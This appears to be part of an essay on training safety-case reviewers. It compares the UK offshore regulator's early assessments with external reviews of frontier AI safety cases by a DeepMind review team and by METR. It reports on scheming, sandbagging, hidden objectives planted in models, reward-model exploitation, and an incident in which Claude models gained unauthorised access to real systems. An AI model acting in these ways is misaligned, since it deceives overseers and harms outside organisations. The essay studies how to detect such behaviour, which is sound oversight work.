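HSE had accepted only 102 safety cases by the end of May 1995 (Hansard, 1995). By the November deadline it had accepted 225 for existing installations (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*). It accepted at least 123 in the last six months, or more than 20 a month, compared with fewer than six a month over the previous year and a half.

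Much of this acceleration may reflect real progress. In 1994 a significant number of cases were waiting for answers on only one or two topics, and the early cases had settled many common questions. But HSE was also under pressure, because refusing a case at the deadline would have shut down a working installation.

HSE refused none of the cases, but it let companies fix problems before it decided, so an outsider couldn't tell from the final decisions alone whether it had negotiated carefully or would have accepted anything. One company withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig for work in British waters after HSE objected that the company had neither shown the risks to be tolerable nor committed to improvements. Baily also reported that HSE accepted many cases on the promise of improvements. Some of these promises were to improve the analysis as well as the equipment, so HSE accepted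 those cases while work to understand the risks was still under way.

### Claims that safety improved

For the interim evaluation, researchers at Aberdeen University interviewed 78 managers and surveyed 1,102 offshore workers. Managers generally supported safety cases, but many felt the process was too bureaucratic and inflexible. Drilling companies complained that the regulations were designed for large production platforms. Among the workers, 72% said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. This is weak evidence that the assessors were doing a good job, especially since more than one in five workers thought HSE wrote the safety cases itself.

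HSE also estimated that planned improvements could cut the risk of death by about 70%. It based this on companies' own calculations for 13 installations, which gave a total of about 4 expected deaths a year before the improvements and 1.2 afterwards. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE warned that other changes, including commercial ones, probably explained some of the drop. A year later, Baily wrote that the safety case regime had reduced average individual risk by about 70%. Baily did not mention HSE's warning, or say that many of the improvements were still only plans.

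The industry's own figures can't show that the reviewers' judgment prevented injuries either. The UK Offshore Operators Association credited a 44% fall in the frequency of injuries between 1988–89 and 1993–94 to the money and effort companies had spent on meeting the new regulations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements*. But HSE accepted most of the safety cases after that period, and companies had started changing their platforms soon after the disaster, partly to comply with a 1989 rule about emergency valves on pipelines. Preparing for review may still have prevented some injuries.

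### Writing down what they had learned

HSE later published principles for assessing offshore safety cases and revised them in 2004 and 2006. It described the 2006 edition, *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, as "distilled experience". The edition has 36 principles for both assessors and the companies whose cases they assess.

Most of the 2006 changes followed new regulations, but some of these dealt with problems the first assessors had met. In the 1990s, companies planning a new installation had to send HSE a safety case for its design, but some arrived too late for HSE's comments to make much difference. The new regulations replaced these cases with an earlier and simpler notification. They also dropped the specific requirement to calculate risks numerically, which had confused companies so much that some thought they didn't have to calculate anything. The 2006 principles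 leave companies and assessors to judge how much calculation a case needs.

Under one of the principles, companies should use a systematic process to identify every reasonably foreseeable major hazard. A beginner can use this principle to check whether a company followed such a process, but not to find the hazards the process missed. HSE now also publishes separate guides for its specialists, such as those who assess diving or electrical systems, in its *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance*.

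### Australia starts with a training programme

More is known about training at Australia's National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority, which opened on 1 January 2005. The new regulator could build on the safety case system that state governments had already been running there. Its first chief executive, John Clegg, had been operations manager of the Offshore Division at Britain's HSE, according to Energy News Bulletin. Barrell had written a report in 1996 on what such a regulator needed, which listed the skills its staff should have and set out a plan for training them.

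The Australian government asked three experts, led by the head of Norway's offshore regulator, to review the authority after its first three years. In *Review of the National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority Operational Activities*, Ognedal, Griffiths and Lake (2008) called the authority's training and competency programme "commendable". Companies and unions had many complaints, but most of the people the team met praised the staff's competence.

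Even so, the review team found inconsistencies between all the authority's teams. Companies that dealt with more than one team said they got different interpretations of the same rules. Since the evidence came largely from interviews and written submissions, it doesn't show how often two teams would have reached different decisions on the same case. The authority could have measured this by giving some cases to two teams.

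Many companies had stopped arguing with the assessors and changed their safety cases as asked, even when they disagreed, because that was the easiest way to get the cases accepted. Ognedal and colleagues worried that companies would stop feeling responsible for their own cases. This deference is also bad for the assessors, because an assessor who makes a mistake may never hear about it and will take the company's agreement as a sign that she was right.

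Some people told the review team that the authority assessed new installations entirely on paper and might not visit them for up to a year after they started running. The team recommended an inspection when operations began. An early visit could also have revealed a mistake like the one made in Britain about explosion pressure.

During the authority's first three years, injuries stayed level while reported incidents and leaks increased significantly. But the industry was expanding fast and was short of experienced workers, so these figures are a poor test of the assessors, as the falling injury rate was in Britain.

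### What experts from other fields could not supply

Britain could begin without experienced reviewers partly because the hazards were familiar. Engineers already understood fires, explosions and ship collisions, and often had a standard to check equipment against. For example, when assessors questioned a device for separating gas from drilling mud, they could point out that it didn't meet the UK standard. Reviewers of frontier AI have much less knowledge of the hazards and far fewer standards to rely on. HSE also had many similar installations to assess, so the lessons from one case often applied to the next.

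But HSE could not borrow anyone who had spent years deciding whether whole offshore installations were safe enough and learning whether those decisions were right. It did have a chance to check its early work. Companies had to submit revised cases every three years, and from 1997 HSE expected about 60 a year. By then, assessors would also have inspection reports on many of the installations. HSE could have counted the problems that the first assessors had missed, and so learned what they tended to overlook. It could also have compared cases from the last six months before the deadline with earlier ones to see whether the rush had lowered standards, though a difference wouldn't have proved this, because the later cases may have been harder.

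## The first outside reviews of frontier AI safety cases

When outsiders began reviewing safety arguments for frontier AI in 2025, they had even less experience to draw on than Britain's offshore regulator had in 1991. Two groups have described their reviews in enough detail to compare them. One was a team of six that reviewed a safety case published by Google DeepMind. The other is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models and has reviewed a series of risk reports by the AI company Anthropic. A risk report serves much the same purpose as a safety case, because in it the company argues from evidence that the danger from its models is low.

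### Six reviewers and a published case

DeepMind's case is about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Stripped down, DeepMind argued that:

- a model with such goals could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation;
- its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm. Anyone who has taken a short course in logic can confirm that, so the reviewers spent most of their time working out what the premises meant and whether to believe them.

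The reviewers came from Arcadia Impact, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Between them they knew about safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning, and AI evaluations (tests of what a model can do). Some had never worked on a safety case before, but they could learn from Robin Bloomfield, who co-developed the Assurance 2.0 method the team used and helped plan and write up the review.

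*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes roughly these steps:

1. The team read about safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each member read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. The team worked out what the case covered and what decision it was for. Two members then checked the logic of one branch of the argument each and criticised each other's work.
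4. They described the system as best they could, brainstormed ways it might lead to severe harm, and developed four of them.
5. They weighed the test results, read the sources DeepMind had cited and looked for counterexamples.
6. They wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case is not good enough.

Each reviewer spent about a day a week for three months, which came to about four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the two sides did not argue the points through.

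### What the six found

Some of the findings required patience more than experience. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind had also limited the case to "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting the point, a gap that a beginner could have found by checking.

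The reviewers then looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code. The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss was less than half their threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike is a fair counterexample to DeepMind's main claim, which, as written, covered severe harm of any kind. A defender of the safety case could reply that it was about deliberate sabotage, whereas both incidents were accidents.

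The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities those tasks tested in real use. The hospital robot's trials have the same problem, because they included nobody on the floor.

Other findings depended on knowing what a safety case in another industry would include. The reviewers looked for a structured list of hazards, a target for acceptable risk, and an estimate of the remaining risk, but found none of them. They also objected that DeepMind relied on testing the finished product. In aviation or nuclear power, a developer would also have to show that it had built the system carefully and that its organisation managed safety well. A reviewer who had worked only in AI might not have noticed any of these gaps.

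The quality of the review is hard to judge. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards thinking it safe. That is a sensible way to find flaws, but it will produce a long list for almost any case, and they had no sound case for comparison. The trial of *BMJ* referees had the same weakness. Some of the complaints were that DeepMind hadn't followed the conventions of the reviewers' own framework. The reviewers also judged the case as support for a decision to deploy the model, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. They acknowledged that the gaps reflected the state of the field and weren't unique to DeepMind.

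### Experience and first impressions

The most direct evidence about experience in this review comes from the reviewers' first impressions. They read the case and wrote down their doubts only a week after finishing their background reading, but their combined notes contained many of the concerns they later developed in the structured review. The number of concerns each reviewer could identify straight away was "clearly correlated" with experience in AI, evaluations and safety assurance.

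This fits the research on fire commanders, but the evidence is weak. The team gave no figure for the correlation, and with only six people, a correlation between two rankings has to be nearly 0.9 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The reviewers also combined three kinds of experience. Someone might have spotted more problems because of her years on railway safety cases or because of her one year testing language models, and the advice for training newcomers would depend heavily on which it was.

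Nobody knew the true list of flaws, so the team could judge early doubts only by what its members later concluded. If the experienced members had more influence over the final list, their first impressions would match it better even if they were no better at finding real flaws. A similar difficulty arose with the Marines who learned to agree with a panel of three experts.

The result for the combined notes may be more useful to anyone short of experienced reviewers. Before training, the *BMJ*'s referees each found a little under 30% of the major errors in a paper. If six reviewers each independently noticed 30% of the flaws in a safety case, they would find 88% between them. Real reviewers would do worse, since some flaws are obvious to everyone and others to no one. But a mixed team could still make up for some inexperience this way if its members read the case separately before discussing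 it.

At the end, the six also reread their first notes and found several significant points they had never followed up. One was that DeepMind had treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be able to do it partly. Another was that the case mixed two kinds of argument, one that the model lacks an ability and one that people would stop it from using that ability. Over six weeks of structured work, the six had added a lot of detail but lost track of some good early doubts. Rereading the first notes takes about an hour, and any trainee could learn to do it.

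Everyone did the background reading, so the review can't show whether the newcomers would have noticed just as much without it. *Lessons from External Review* recommends a workshop and a small practice case for new teams, but doesn't report that this team tried either.

### METR's first review

METR had much more access than the DeepMind reviewers. Anthropic wrote its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), "as practice" for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

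Anthropic gave METR a draft of its sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) explains that METR could read a draft of an internal review, some of the underlying data and the parts of the report that Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. METR could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It published its review on 28 October, after both sides had revised their documents several times.

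METR's most productive step was to send Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on and ask whether it could confirm each one. One assumption concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Investigators read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but it becomes less trustworthy if the developer has rewarded or penalised the model for what it writes there. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of this in training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

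To know that this assumption mattered, someone had to understand how developers train models. METR has now published the checklist, which it adapted from one it used when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5, so a newcomer can ask the same question without that background. This is how a reviewer's relational tacit knowledge can become teachable. The newcomer would still need help judging whether the answer is good enough.

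METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing Anthropic employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account matched Anthropic's, though a single interview is weak confirmation. METR said it couldn't directly verify some of the figures Anthropic gave it, such as how much more computing had gone into one model than into another.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion, and critical if it would probably change the conclusion. It found no critical issues and agreed that the risk was low. One minor issue was that Anthropic's practice exercises in auditing models showed little about whether Anthropic would catch subtler problems.

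### The second and third reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared a draft of the report on 11 February, METR sent back a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic had revised the report by 3 March. METR had asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points.

METR published a review of each version of the report and recommends reading the review of the original. Publishing both helps teaching as well as openness. A trainee who reads only the final version sees a report its writers have already repaired, whereas the two reviews show her what the reviewers objected to and what changed. METR also listed the issues it had removed, all of which concerned what the report argued or disclosed. Most of HSE's notes to offshore companies had a similar effect.

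One exchange shows judgment that would be hard to put on a checklist. Anthropic told METR that a set of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published results implied. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but also slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments, an inference that a less careful reviewer might have missed.

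METR's third review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, came out in May 2026. It examined whether Opus 4.6 could automate research in ways that might lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic said it could not, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

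METR criticised the survey at length. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a less than 50% chance. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic would have reported the same result. Respondents could see from the title and introduction that the survey was meant to help rule the danger in or out, and one table covered abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because people had found this difficult in its own earlier trials.

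Five of the 16 participants had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, but it thought the report's evidence wasn't enough to show this. It also said it hadn't looked closely at whether AI research is a good early indicator for other sciences, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Saying this openly was useful, since experts are often skilled in only some parts of their field.

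| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 |
| Change in issues between drafts | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor removed | 1 significant and 1 minor removed |
| METR's view of the main conclusion | Agreed | Agreed, with weaker support for some claims | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

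### What a quiet few weeks can show

In March, METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". In May it made a similar point about months of use. Frontier AI reviewers rarely get this kind of feedback on outcomes, and METR was right to use it, though how much it should count depends on the claim.

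Bloomfield and Rushby's ratio helps judge how much a lack of reports should count as evidence. If Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, some of its many users would probably have noticed within months and said so publicly, so their silence is good evidence that it can't. But a few quiet weeks would be likely whether or not the model had a dangerous tendency that appears very rarely, so they are weak evidence that it doesn't. For much the same reason, the Nimrod's 30 years of flying should have reassured officials less than it did.

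Evidence from public use also arrives too late to inform the decision to release a model. A reviewer advising on that decision would have only the developer's report and her own tests. In May, METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

Feedback can also be slower than it looks, because a record can appear clean when nobody has searched the right files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before METR began its March review, and nobody knew about it until August, seven months later. The model was undergoing a security test and had been told it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected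 it to the internet. The incident wasn't a catastrophe, and because it happened during a test, it doesn't contradict what METR said about public use.

Anthropic found the January incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant set. The company looked again because an outsider was going to read its files, and this benefit of review doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill.

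### Reviews since May 2026

In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those with goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". METR has reviewed two sections of the report.

The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers called it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, as it had with the March and May reviews, but removed nothing.

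By then Anthropic had announced a closer arrangement, in which a METR team gets access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, including how tests can mislead, and must be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company. Evaluators working inside a developer should be able to find out much sooner whether their earlier judgments were right, but they may also come to trust their hosts, as the Glasgow physicists did in Moscow.

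The first results came on 5 November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was over how Anthropic described the speedup AI gave its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just under 2, and it said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Reviewers needed access to both versions to notice the difference, but not much expertise in AI.

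Outsiders will find it hard to learn from this review. METR says in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. But a trainee elsewhere can't weigh the evidence herself and compare her answer with METR's, as she partly can with the earlier reviews. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a trainee who saw everything might not find a clear right answer.

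The August report also described a problem outside the areas METR usually reviews. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons had not covered the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. METR had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report. A reviewer who read them might still have missed the gap, because it lay in how Anthropic ran its systems. To find it, she would have had to ask whether the filters covered every use of the model.

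### Are the reviewers improving?

METR reviewed five Anthropic reports or sections of reports in just over a year. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it also assessed the risk at four companies without starting from a developer's case. Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes worked on both the March and October reviews, so some people are gaining experience. This is still very little experience compared with the 64 cases in the offshore regulator's early batch.

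The staff survey offers a small before-and-after comparison. In March, METR already thought 16 people were too few to rely on and worried that Anthropic's follow-up might have pressured the five who first gave concerning answers, but it repeated that all five had changed their answers. By May, it knew that one had never directly answered, and it listed many more problems with the survey. This may be partly because the reviewers had become more skilled. However, the survey was now the main evidence they had to judge, and Anthropic had since shown them the questions and told them more about the follow-up. Reviewers with more time and better documents usually find more problems, even if their skills haven't improved.

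Counting issues doesn't settle whether METR's reviewing improved. METR withdrew fewer issues in each successive review, which might mean that it was raising fewer mistaken objections, or just that the third review covered a much shorter argument. A reviewer can drop an issue because the developer fixed the report, supplied a missing fact, or talked the reviewer out of a sound objection. The counts for the first review are especially hard to interpret because some of the issues in the final version were new.

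METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in each of the first three reviews, and again in November. Both a good reviewer and a lenient one would agree if the conclusions were right, so, as with HSE's assessors, an outsider couldn't tell them apart by their verdicts. METR's detailed criticism is better evidence that it was paying attention. In May it accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, which an organisation that only wanted to please the developer would have had little reason to do.

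The reviewers have no known answers to check their judgments against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies don't make standard claims that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, a reviewer can quickly learn whether a developer miscounted a survey, but not whether she herself was right to accept that a model was safe.

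It is hard to tell from these reviews which team's background was more useful, because the teams also had different cases, methods and access. The DeepMind reviewers, who had experience of conventional safety cases, complained most about missing definitions, hazard lists and risk targets. METR, which spends much of its time testing models, found more problems with particular experiments and with how Anthropic had trained its models. This is what one would expect if reviewers notice what their previous work has taught them to look for, but access also affected what they could find. The DeepMind team had to work mostly from a published paper, so it could hardly have corrected a statement about training that only the developer could check. METR could ask for a missing fact and often get it within days, so it had less reason to treat the gap as a finding.

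## Exercises with known answers: giving AI reviewers feedback

METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but nobody could tell it whether that judgement was correct. In a known-answer exercise, the organisers know which flaws are present, so they can tell reviewers the same day what they missed.

An employer could learn more about a reviewer from a few such exercises than from a career of real decisions. Suppose careful reviewers find 45% of the planted flaws in a safety case and careless ones find 30%. An employer thinks a recruit is equally likely to be either, and gives her four practice cases with ten flaws each. She finds 18 of the 40. If the flaws are equally hard to find, a careful reviewer is about seven times as likely as a careless one to get that score, so the employer can be about 88% sure she is careful. In the earlier example, 20 real acceptances without a disaster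 left the employer only 55% sure.

Medical journals planted errors in papers to test their referees. People who study frontier AI have mostly planted flaws in the models themselves.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then had four teams try to identify it. The objective concerned the reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the language model on fake documents describing made-up biases in reward models, and it learned to exploit those biases. They also trained it to conceal what it was doing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

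Anthropic cited this game, and a similar one with AI investigators, in its first risk report. METR called the approach promising but thought Anthropic might be overstating the results. The planted behaviours were "broad, common, easily-triggered and surprising", so it was to be expected that people and AI investigators caught them, especially with access to the training data. The game provided little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated problems, which was what METR wanted to know.

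Access to the training data mattered because the fake documents were part of it, so a team that could search the data had a chance of finding the biases written down. A developer's own staff can usually search the training data, but an outside reviewer often can't.

METR's objection is a good reason not to treat success in the game as evidence that a developer would catch everything, but a weaker reason not to use such games for practice, since beginners need easy cases first. METR itself suggested that Anthropic test its monitoring on models with planted behaviours, or on real incidents people had found.

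### A harder game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with more difficult targets. A sandbagging model hides what it can do so that it looks less capable in tests than it is. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging. Marks and colleagues included no harmless models, so their game couldn't measure how often a team would raise a false alarm.

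The investigators first practised on simple models and learned their results afterwards. Their methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger. In the real game, they spent 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed a sandbagger and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed and raised their score to two out of five, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

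This supports METR's objection, because methods that did well on easy models failed on hard ones. It doesn't show that the investigators were worse than guessing, since someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and ten models are too few for statistics. Their models may also have been harder to catch than ones that learn to sandbag by accident, because people had trained them to fool investigators.

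Trainers could borrow the game's scoring rules, which penalise both misses and false alarms and give no credit for lucky guesses. To win, the investigators had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was. A referee also had to find their evidence reasonably clear.

Once they knew the answers, both teams tried other methods, and several looked promising. Taylor and colleagues did not treat this as strong evidence that the investigators could have won. The same caution applies to using old accidents for training, because the hot duct on the Nimrod is much easier to notice once you know what burned.

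### Many models instead of one

People can play each of these games only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models so that researchers could run many tests. They chose 14 hidden behaviours and planted each in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers. Others are closer to the subtle problems METR had in mind, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treating everyone else normally.

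An AI agent did the investigating, so the results don't measure how well people would do. The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58% using the best of the tools the researchers gave it. The scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, it did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with conversation alone. If a training course always planted flaws in the same way, its graduates might be good at finding only flaws planted that way.

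The agent also failed when it had the evidence in front of it. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for an attempt to please the user. When the agent read such summaries, it also questioned the models only about a third as often. People who read a developer's summary before the full safety case might ask fewer questions too, and a trainer could easily test this by giving the summary to only half the class.

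The difficulty of a planted flaw is hard to predict. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports tests in which an AI agent used several tools to investigate 163 models with planted biases. Among models with a gender bias, one of the tools revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of their original quality in conversation. Among models with a racial bias, it revealed more in those that were more accurate in their own field. Neither relationship held for every bias, so organisers should try each flaw on a few people before using it to score anyone.

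### From investigating models to judging arguments

These games test people or agents who investigate a model, but a safety reviewer usually has to judge what someone else has written about a model, often without being able to use it.

Organisers could combine the two. Taylor and colleagues have released their models, so a separate team could write a safety case for each, arguing that the model isn't hiding anything. Some of those cases would be wrong, and the organisers would know which. Reviewers would then get quick feedback on whether they should have accepted a case, which is the decision real work teaches them least about. The feedback would cover only whether the model was sandbagging, so it couldn't teach reviewers how much remaining risk is tolerable.

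### TASTE and the limits of expert agreement

For many questions in AI safety, nobody knows the right answer, so people who build tests use expert opinion instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. A model reads two proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would match them 77% of the time.

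They made the labels as follows:

1. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions.
2. Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, working alone at first.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That person's preference became the label.
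5. They removed some pairs so that no proposal appeared in more than ten.

Each label is therefore one confident person's opinion. To get the 77%, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. That is a lot in such a young field, but someone with that much experience at a nuclear weapons laboratory would be a beginner.

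The selection also makes the researchers look more consistent than they usually were. When they first scored proposals written for the same question, they agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgments. Requiring a two-point gap raised it to 83% but left fewer than 20 pairs. A test that needs clear answers can sensibly leave out close calls, but a trainee may need the most practice on them.

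Some of the extra agreement probably came from correcting mistakes. In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Two people can talk until they agree about that, but they need an experiment to find out whether they are right. Nobody carried out the proposals before writing the labels, so a model or a trainee who disagreed with a label may have had better judgment than the person who wrote it.

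Scoring by results can give a different impression from scoring by agreement with experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design and interpret experiments on eight research problems scored by results. The best model, Opus 5.5, did better than the human baseline, which was the best expert attempt at each problem, and Sherburn estimates that it used computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently. An organisation that measured only agreement with experts could not discover that someone was better than them. However, this result doesn't show that the TASTE labels are wrong, because the two studies tested different models on different tasks.

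A low score can also come from misunderstanding the task. The researchers and the AI models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models still gave the question too much weight. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

Even Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance, and chance could explain every other model's score. The lowest score was about 41%, but the differences between models may not mean much. Random guessing on 92 separate questions would usually produce a score between 40% and 60%, and the real range is probably wider because the 92 pairs contain only 50 proposals. One wrong human label on a proposal could affect up to ten pairs.

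### A trial of reviewer training

An organisation could test a course for safety reviewers without relying on opinion by planting ten flaws in a safety case. It would randomly assign reviewers to take the course or spend the same weeks on ordinary review work, then ask everyone to review the case. The trial could be designed to detect a rise in the share of flaws found, from an assumed 30% without the course to 45% with it. The *BMJ*'s referees found about 30% before training.

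It first has to decide how often it can accept being wrong. A common choice is 5% significance, which means that a useless course would have only a 5% chance of seeming to make a difference, along with 80% power, which means that a course producing the full rise would have an 80% chance of showing it. Count each reviewer's success or failure with one flaw as one judgment. The number of judgments needed in each group is then

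n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the improvement. If each reviewer judges ten flaws, 160 judgments per group would take 16 reviewers.

Ten judgments from one reviewer are less informative than one judgment from each of ten reviewers, because a thorough reviewer tends to find more flaws of every kind and a tired one tends to miss more. The calculation above treats them as equally informative, so the organisation has to multiply the calculated number of judgments by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer.

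| Correlation between one reviewer's judgments | Multiply by | Reviewers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 45 |
| 1 | 10 | 160 |

In the last row, every reviewer finds either all ten flaws or none, so nine of the ten flaws add no information. The real correlation would be much lower, and the organisation could estimate it from a small pilot. With a correlation of 0.1, giving everyone a second case would cut the number of reviewers in each group only from 31 to 24, while raising almost every other cost of the trial. The organisation also needs spare reviewers because some will drop out, as they did at the *BMJ*.

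People who take the course together aren't independent either. If one excellent teacher trains all 31, the trial can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the teacher. Several teachers with small classes would be better, though the trial would then need more reviewers.

Testing more reviewers won't show whether a course improves their reviewing in general or only helps them find the particular flaws in the test. Suppose 30% of reviewers find each of the ten flaws before the course. If the course covers three of the flaws and raises the share to 80% for each of those, but does nothing for the other seven, the average will rise to 45% and the course will look like a general success. To tell the difference, the organisation would have to report results for each flaw separately and use several cases, with flaws planted by people who haven't seen the course.

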